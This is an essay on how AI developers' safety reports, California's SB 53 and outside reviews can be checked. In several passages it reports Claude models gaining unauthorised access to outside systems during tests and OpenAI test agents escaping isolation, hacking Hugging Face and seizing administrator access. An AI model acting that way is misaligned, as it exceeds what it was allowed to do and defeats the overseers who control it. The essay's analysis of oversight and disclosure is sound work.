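Some terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR had begun the misalignment review before this announcement and did not have that access for it. Giving up the veto would also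 help readers little if Anthropic kept a broad right to redact.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, a problem that better access alone would not solve. Cotra, who works with METR but was writing personally, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists elsewhere could reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from bad ones. Her argument seems right for claims such as "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", because two careful people could read the same material and disagree. A claim that monitoring covers a particular kind of internal use is easier to verify, since an inspector could check the monitoring directly.

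### The incident Anthropic's own search missed

Preparing material for outside reviewers can also uncover facts the developer had missed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

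Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents not only to the misconfiguration but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

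Anthropic's original count of three incidents was honest but wrong. More candour would not have corrected it, because the company did not know about the fourth. Having to assemble the raw records for someone else helped correct the count. If Anthropic had only filled in a questionnaire on the number of incidents, it would have reported three.

### Testimony from someone who wrote the reports

Employees can know things that neither a published report nor an invited reviewer will reveal, such as whether the people doing the tests had enough time. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and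 that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, a problem he did not attribute to a missing rule.

Robinson described OpenAI's method as trial and error, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

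The reply does not really answer the criticism, because a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still work in the way Robinson objects to. A better answer is that OpenAI had, as Cotra notes, reported slowing part of its training to improve safety. This is at least a specific case of the company giving up speed, but it came after a series of incidents, which is roughly what we would expect if Robinson is right.

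Because of his job, Robinson is unusually well placed to describe how OpenAI produced its reports. In the quoted passages, he doesn't say that any of the 12 contained a false statement, and the passages don't support that inference. His testimony is mainly relevant to whether a company that publishes a careful-looking report is actually careful.

A resignation essay is still one person's account, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. If one of 100 safety employees resigns and writes that the culture is broken, the public reads the same essay whether 10 or 90 of the 100 think so. Giving up a senior job is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong about how typical their experience was.

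Outsiders can't infer much from the others' silence either. Current employees have salaries and friendships to protect, and may owe their employer confidentiality. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation, and the dismissals may have been justified. But colleagues with doubts could easily see them as a reason to keep quiet, unless the law clearly protected employees who spoke up.

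"The culture is broken" is also about as hard to check as "comprehensive safety measures". The complaint about pace is more useful, because OpenAI must have records of when each round of safety tests began, when the results came in and when the company decided to launch. With those dates for the 12 launches, an outside reviewer could see how often the decision came before the results, and whether the gap between the two had been shrinking.

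## Missing AI safety reports and California's reporting law

Robinson criticized safety reports that OpenAI had published. Other reports came out late or never appeared, although the developers had promised governments to be open about their safety work. Developers faced no specific penalty for a missing report until 1 January 2026, when a California law, SB 53, made some of these reports compulsory.

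### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to posing them.

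The companies also promised to report publicly on how they applied their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They didn't specify a deadline, format or frequency for these reports, so whether one is late is a matter of opinion, unlike with the frameworks, which had a fixed deadline.

METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) by March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver and Magic had published theirs months before the deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published in the last days before the Paris summit or as it opened, and xAI published only a draft. The count also included Nvidia. The eight signatories missing from the count were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax.

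These absences do not all mean the same thing. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it may have had no frontier models left to report on. IBM later earned the highest score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so it was not a particularly secretive company. The commitments created no register of overdue companies and no penalty for missing the deadline, so companies had little reason to explain a missing report.

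### Three late or missing reports

xAI's draft applied only to future models that it was not yet developing, and it promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May 2025. The Midas Project, a US watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed this out within days, but xAI does not seem to have explained the delay publicly. On 9 July it released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published its final framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August.

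Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, also without a safety report. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. On 16 April it published a short model card, which experts criticised for lacking detail, and on 28 April it published a fuller one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks.

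OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. A month later, it launched a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1.

| Document | Model released, or document promised | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's final framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 days |
| xAI's card for Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
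| Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | – |

Google and xAI may well have run the tests before release, as Google and Hendrycks said, so the delays are weak evidence that they skipped testing. But a model card published six weeks after release comes too late for anyone who had to decide during those weeks whether to rely on the model.

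All three companies relied on categories they had defined themselves. Google called its release "experimental", OpenAI said its model was not "frontier", and xAI's rules covered only "future" models. A company that decides how to classify a model can also decide whether it owes a report.

### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature cited inconsistent voluntary reporting as a reason to make reports compulsory, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model mainly by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has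 more duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set how strict the developer's rules must be. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. As written, the law seems to let a developer change a rule and release a model under the new rule before telling the public.

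Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report need only contain basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A developer can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information.

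These rules would have removed most of the excuses used in 2025. OpenAI could not exempt a model above the computing threshold by saying it was not frontier, though outsiders cannot easily check how much computing power a developer used. Google's excuse would be harder to use, but still possible. The law does not treat a model as released if a developer gives it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A company could try to describe an experimental release this way, although the argument would be weak for a product offered to the general public.

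The law does not require a transparency report for models used only inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn more about such models from them but the public will not.

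The law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. They do not have to say whether the redacted material would make them look better or worse.

### Penalties for false statements and broken rules

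The Global Compact removes companies only for failing to file, so a company can avoid removal by filing an almost empty report. SB 53 also penalises some false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework.

| What a large developer does | Penalty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publishes no framework or transparency report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following its framework | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
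| Describes its framework accurately but breaks it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Publishes a weak framework and follows it | None, if the framework covers the required topics |

The third row addresses decoupling directly. A developer that skips a test its framework requires now breaks the law even if it never claims to have run it. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest mistake about what the framework required is not automatically a defence.

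A developer that discovers it has broken its own framework and says so has admitted a violation, and the law does not explicitly offer leniency to companies that come forward. The state could still be lenient, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Developers would have more reason to disclose violations if the law promised leniency for doing so.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and they apply only to large developers. SB 53 also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for doing so.

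The fine is also small by industry standards. Suppose a test required by the framework would delay a release by ten days and cost the developer $30 million in lost sales. A single $1 million fine would be cheaper, even if the state were certain to find out. The law does not specify how to count violations, and a court that counted each day separately could impose a much larger total. For now, a developer probably has more to fear from a lawsuit that makes its internal records public than from the fine.

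### Does liability lead to vaguer promises?

A developer that can be fined for breaking a specific promise has a reason to make a vaguer one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. Johnston meant that this was easy to do, and it is even easier with a plan that contains few specific commitments.

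Vagueness could cancel much of what readers gain from penalties for false statements. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 80% of the good ones and 70% of the poor ones printed a claim that nobody would check, so a company that printed it had about a 33% chance of being good. If a penalty meant that only 30% of the poor companies printed the claim, that chance would rise to about 53%. But if lawyers also persuaded half of the good companies that printed the claim to replace it with something vaguer, the chance would fall to about 36%.

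Evidence from corporate finance suggests the worry is reasonable. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied companies facing 827 shareholder lawsuits over their disclosures. After being sued, the companies gave investors less information rather than improving what they disclosed. However, these companies were reacting to actual lawsuits, while nearly all AI developers have so far faced only the possibility of a lawsuit under SB 53.

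The evidence from the AI industry is mixed. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law and said that its older, more ambitious safety policy would remain voluntary. This appears to limit what the state can enforce. But the law bans false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so Anthropic could still break the law by misdescribing its practices in the voluntary document.

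Developers also loosened their promises for other reasons. In April 2025, before SB 53 contained any of these duties, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic turned some of the firm promises in its voluntary policy into public goals, mainly because, it said, it was difficult to hold back alone while competitors carried on. Competition explains both changes at least as well as liability does.

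Nobody seems to have compared, clause by clause, the frameworks from before and after the law took effect. OpenAI will soon provide a useful case, because it is rewriting its safety rules after a hacking incident in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A researcher could count the rules in the old and new versions whose violation an outsider could detect.

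### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required for such a model. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and said this one could not.

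OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The Midas Project replied that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That seems like good practice, but an unclear rule is hard to enforce because a court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and it does not appear to have brought a case over this release.

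This allegation began with outsiders reading what OpenAI had published. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". An earlier draft required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so a developer could apparently comply by saying that it rarely uses them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill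 after the technology industry lobbied them.

### A hack that the law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

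The threshold is high. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which the law limits to four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

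A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Hacking a company without injuring anybody falls well below that threshold. The fourth kind comes closest because it requires no actual harm. The state would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The complaint says OpenAI discovered that it had lost control days later, when Hugging Face told the company about the attack. A developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

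The state will publish its first anonymised summary of reported incidents in 2027 at the earliest. That summary may list very few incidents, even though the complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A low official count would not be good evidence that such events are rare.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted to make developers monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a developer's internal controls.

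The proposed definition of an incident would cover something like the Hugging Face attack, which is an improvement, but it is tailored closely to that attack. The complaint also alleges that swarms of experimental agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The definition would apparently exclude this because no third party was the victim, although such access could be just as dangerous.

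### California sues under older laws

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far.

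The allegations nevertheless resemble what SB 53 forbids. The state says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state may have preferred the older laws because they don't require a catastrophic risk, or because those policies were not part of OpenAI's published framework. The remedies also differ, since SB 53's penalty section offers only fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the unfair competition penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

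OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and strengthened its safeguards. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the investigators. No court has yet decided whether any of OpenAI's statements were misleading.

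The case still matters for developers' voluntary promises. If the state wins on the deception claims, a developer could be liable under ordinary consumer law for misleading statements about safety, including statements that SB 53 does not cover.

### Assessments of the first year

In a November 2026 assessment published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US policy institute, Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They see its main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. In their view, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the industry's claims.

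The first half of that description fits the law much better than the second. SB 53 gives the state confidential summaries and incident reports, but no inspectors and no right to test a model. Singer and colleagues say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. After finishing their work on the assessment, some contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. One writer now works at Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

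California lawmakers are trying to fill this gap. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on 7 December that the proposed Assure Act would put outside auditors inside the largest developers. The act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began.

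New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee large developers.

The EU goes further. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice must give regulators their framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models, including material they may leave out of any public version. Under the AI Act, regulators can also demand documents, test a model themselves and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Outside readers get little direct benefit from these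 powers because most of what regulators receive stays confidential. But a developer has more reason to make its public claims match its evidence if it must show that evidence to regulators.

### Who may report a breach

Without inspectors, California depends heavily on employees to reveal what a published report leaves out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

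The law strongly protects the employees it covers. An employee who sues needs to show only that reporting probably contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who notices that colleagues skipped a required test may not be covered, and it seems an independent contractor would not be either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, so "illusion" is too strong a word. However, that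 law would not help the engineer if skipping the test was dangerous but legal.

SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the authority to act. It would not have protected Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*, which was addressed to the public. A general complaint that the company's culture is broken would not easily count as evidence of a specific danger either. An employee with dated records showing that a launch went ahead before a test required by the framework would have a much better case, because the law makes skipping that test a violation. This is true only if the framework clearly says which tests must come before a launch.

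## How to tell a substantive report from boilerplate

Most readers of a developer's report know no one inside the company who can show them dated test records, so they have only the published text. They want to know which parts of it a company with poor safety practice would have struggled to write. Even an impressive feature is almost no evidence of good practice if any competent writer could have added it in an afternoon.

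Hajin Kim and colleagues used language models to look for useful features in more than 15,000 sustainability reports from over 2,100 US companies. They acknowledge in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that there is no objective measure of report quality, so they measured things readers complain about, such as vague sentences, a lack of figures, missing bad news and promotional language, which they call "fluff". Readers can use measures like these to distinguish vague sentences from precise ones, but not to check whether the precise ones are true.

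### Length, polish and experience

As sustainability reporting spread, many reports became fluffier, less specific and less quantitative, according to Trellis, which covered the study. Companies that had reported for longer did write better reports, but mainly because the better reporters had started earlier. According to Accounting Today's *Sustainability reports getting fluffier*, most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers looked at changes within each company and controlled for general trends over time. A long reporting history is therefore little reason to place extra trust in a company's latest report.

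Professional layout is no better as a guide. Companies that adopted the Global Reporting Initiative's standard published more tables, but their reports had a lower density of quantities. *Decoupling in Sustainability Reporting* (Cepêda, Monteiro and Aibar-Guzmán, 2025) describes a study of six Dutch companies that ranked highly in two benchmarks of reporting quality. Half of them still practised decoupling, meaning that they didn't do what their reports described. The sample is too small to establish how common this is.

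Length is the easiest feature to fake because a company can always add pages. In the first round of G7 reports, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees wrote more than twice as many pages as Anthropic.

### Numbers, and what they are out of

A reader can measure how quantitative a report is by listing its performance claims and counting how many include a figure. Many claims include none. According to Consulting Magazine (2026), the Global Reporting Initiative analysed 1,000 listed companies and found that they discussed air pollution more than they measured it. Although 91% had published a sustainability report, less than a third gave quantitative data on air pollution.

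*Accounting for the Sustainable Development Goals* found something similar in the 2022 reports of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Seventy-five reports mentioned the UN's 17 development goals, but only 25% gave any figures to support what the company said it was doing about them.

A substantive report also gives the denominator for its figures, such as the number of tests run. If an AI developer reports that its model passed all 50 tests for a dangerous behaviour, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If the model passed all 5,000 tests in a larger set, the upper limit would be about 0.06%. Both limits assume that the tests resemble what users will ask, and that assumption is usually the weakest part of the argument.

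A company can report how many tests it ran and still mislead readers by choosing mostly easy ones. For example, a developer might test its model on 950 crude requests for help with a crime and 50 cleverly disguised ones. If the model refuses all of the crude requests and 10 of the disguised ones, the developer can truthfully report that the model refused 96% of 1,000 harmful requests, even though it refused only 20% of the kind a capable criminal would be likely to send. So a reader needs to know how the developer chose the tests as well as how many there were.

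### Coverage of the biggest harms

A company can publish many figures and still leave out the most important ones. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, developed a way to measure this for environmental reports. They took the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company disclosed and subtracted the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators represented:

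$$\text{selective disclosure} = \frac{\text{indicators disclosed}}{\text{relevant indicators}} - \frac{\text{damage from disclosed indicators}}{\text{total damage}}$$

Their example is a railroad company that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants. It looks more open than it is, because those 22 account for just 51% of the damage the company does. The other rows below use invented figures.

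| Company | Share of indicators disclosed | Share of damage they represent | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad that omits its five worst pollutants | 0.81 (22 of 27) | 0.51 | +0.30 |
| Steelmaker that reports only greenhouse gases | 0.05 (1 of 20) | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| Company that reports everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Company that reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two companies get the same score, so a reader also has to look at how much each company disclosed. A score of zero means only that the company's choice of indicators didn't make it look better than it is.

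Marquis and Toffel applied the measure to 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007 and found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective. A company one standard deviation more damaging scored about 0.10 lower on the selectivity scale, nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, attribute this to campaigners and regulators watching big polluters closely, which makes a misleading report more likely to be caught. The pattern was stronger in countries with many environmental NGOs or strong civil liberties, which supports their explanation.

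The research firm Trucost estimated each company's damage from its revenue in each industry, using typical pollution figures for those industries. A "more damaging" company in this study is therefore mostly one in a dirtier line of business, not necessarily a badly run one. The study is good evidence about which companies get watched, but weaker evidence about whether well-managed companies write more representative reports.

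Kayser and colleagues used the same measure to study which companies join the Global Compact. Of the 2,019 companies in their sample, 109 joined between 2004 and 2008. The average company had a 1.73% chance of joining in a given year. If a company's past disclosures were one standard deviation more misleading, its chance was 1.19%, which is 31% lower. A company that had disclosed ten percentage points more of its relevant indicators had about a 2.0% chance.

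These differences are real, but a reader can't infer much from them about any one company. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be average or one standard deviation more misleading than average. If it joins, the chance that it is average rises from 50% to about 59%. If it doesn't join, the reader learns almost nothing, because more than 98% of both kinds stay out each year. Kayser and colleagues also measured only what companies disclosed before joining, so their results can't show whether the members' later COPs were any good. They note that Kell, who ran the Compact, had admitted believing that 85% of its participants were not truly committed to improving.

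To use this measure for AI, a reader has to decide how much each risk matters. Suppose a developer publishes test results for nine of twelve areas of risk. A reader who thinks the three missing areas contain 60% of the danger would calculate a score of 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35, which is worse than the railroad's, while one who thinks they contain 25% would get zero. Trucost at least supplied weights that the companies hadn't chosen. AI has no accepted set of weights, and a developer that wanted to look good would argue that whatever it left out was unimportant.

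Companies sometimes leave out a target because it doesn't apply to them. Only 17 of the 75 British reports named any of the specific targets beneath the UN goals, but one of the climate targets is to integrate climate measures into national policies, which no retailer can do. The researchers also found, however, that companies neglected targets that plainly did apply to them, such as reducing waste and eliminating forced labour.

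### Bad news

For *Negative disclosures in corporate social responsibility reporting*, Einwiller and Carroll (2020) had pairs of trained students read 75 reports from some of the world's largest companies and mark every admission of a failure, setback or harm. These admissions took up an average of 0.9% of each report, or about three quarters of a page in a report of average length (85 pages). Six reports contained none.

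Other readers can use their coding rule. A bare statement that staff turnover was 12.4% did not count as bad news, but it did if the company added that turnover had risen or that it had missed its target. A company that leaves out that context can publish an unfavourable number that few readers will recognise as such.

The most common admissions concerned greenhouse gas emissions and workplace injuries, which many governments require companies to report anyway. Einwiller and Carroll suspect that companies admit what would come out regardless and keep quiet about the rest. An admission is therefore stronger evidence of candour if outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered the problem without it.

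However, the study covered only the reports, so it can't show whether the companies that admitted more were better or worse run than the others. A longer list of failures might come from a company that looks harder for problems or from one that has more of them. Bad news is useful to a reader mainly because it makes the rest of the report more believable.

Estimates of how much bad news reports contain also depend on the method. The study of British reports scored each one for tone by subtracting negative statements and keywords from positive ones and dividing by the total of the two. The overall score was +0.532, meaning about 77% of the weighted language was positive and 23% negative. The 23% is not directly comparable with Einwiller and Carroll's 0.9%, because they measured the share of page space taken up by factual failures, while the British study excluded neutral text. Anyone quoting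 a figure for how "balanced" reports are should say which method produced it.

A company can easily fake candor about its failures. It can admit to something trivial, such as excess paper use, and hope that readers will give it credit for honesty. It can also bury a serious failure in a long report, which lowers the share of bad news without omitting any.

### Targets set before the result is known

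A target is informative if the company could miss it and outsiders would be able to tell. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and classify each as specific or vague. Their "cheap talk index" is the share of a company's commitments that are vague.

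Bingler and colleagues applied their index of vague climate commitments to 14,584 annual reports from large listed companies for 2010 to 2020. Companies with a higher index increased their total emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, more from 2017 to 2020, but there was no such link over the whole period. For the emissions a company produces itself or causes by buying energy, the link for 2017 to 2020 was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis. Vagueness may have become more revealing as climate promises became fashionable, or the later result may be partly due to chance. The 2017 to 2020 result is a reason to be wary of vague commitments, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular company will do.

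The index is also easy to game. If the company with 12 vague commitments out of 20 added 20 specific but trivial ones, such as replacing the light bulbs in named offices, its index would fall from 60% to 30% even though all 12 vague commitments remained.

Counting commitments would be an even worse test. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) studied 828 US-listed companies and found that larger companies and higher emitters disclosed more commitments and actions than their peers, but not consistently more quantitative targets. Judging companies by their number of commitments would therefore tend to favor the higher emitters.

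In the study by Bingler and colleagues, outside pressure was linked to less vague reporting, but support for outside standards was not. Companies that a large investor group had chosen for direct engagement on climate scored about four to six percentage points lower on the vagueness index than others. Companies that announced they would set targets verified by a third party were no less vague, and those that publicly supported the TCFD recommendations, a voluntary standard for climate reporting, were if anything vaguer.

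Kim and colleagues found the opposite for the TCFD standard. Companies that reported under it used less promotional language and disclosed more bad news. Both findings may be correct. Bingler and colleagues studied public support for the standard and vague commitments in annual reports from around the world, while Kim and colleagues studied American sustainability reports. Neither study shows that the standard caused the difference. For now, readers can infer very little from the name of a reporting standard on a report's cover.

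In AI, the equivalent of a target is a capability threshold that triggers safeguards. Readers can test whether a threshold is specific by giving it to two outsiders with a set of test results and seeing if they agree on whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI's rule for models with "High" cybersecurity risk would have failed this test, since OpenAI and the Midas Project read it differently after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer can also set a clear threshold too high to matter, or move it when a model gets close.

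The best way to spot changed targets is to compare the report with last year's. *Trending Topics in Sustainability Communication* (2025) scored reports on whether they gave a goal, an action, a measure and progress so far for each topic, and did not count forecasts as progress. The study covered only ten multinational companies and didn't check their conduct, so it offers a useful checklist but no evidence that companies with high scores perform better.

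In an hour, a reader can list every dated promise in the old report and look for each one in the new report. Suppose a company made 12 promises and kept seven. If it admits in the new report to missing two and never mentions the other three, it can say that it met seven of nine targets, or 78%. It actually met 58% of the original list. A missed target may just have been ambitious, but it is hard to think of a good reason to drop one without saying so.

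### Named people and changed decisions

Only 21% of the British reports on the UN goals mentioned the goals in the chief executive's or chair's statement. The researchers interpret this as a lack of commitment among senior leaders. This measure is weak because a speechwriter can easily add a mention, and an executive can take the goals seriously without writing about them.

A report is more informative if it names the person accountable for a result. Zou found that investors who reported making a specialist department head accountable were more likely to stay in the PRI, but did not find that their investments did less harm. A company can fake this by naming someone with no power, so a reader of an AI developer's report should check what the named person has the authority to do. "Our head of safety can delay a release, and only the board can overrule them" would be much more informative than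 a job title.

A report can also describe a decision that changed because of a finding. In Einwiller and Carroll's sample, companies mentioned some corrective action in 59% of the passages that admitted a problem, but said precisely how or when they would fix it in only about a third of cases. In others, they expressed little more than an intention to improve. Some reported that they had already fixed the problem, which is reassuring but may mean that they did not disclose it until then.

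None of these studies tested whether companies that describe changed decisions perform better. Such descriptions are valuable because a company usually has to give something up to change a decision, and Berliner and Prakash's results suggest that companies take easy steps more readily than burdensome ones. A good description would include the original plan, the date of the finding that prompted the change, what the company did instead and what it gave up. A developer that left out the original plan could present a launch delayed for commercial reasons as caution.

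### Claims that outsiders can check

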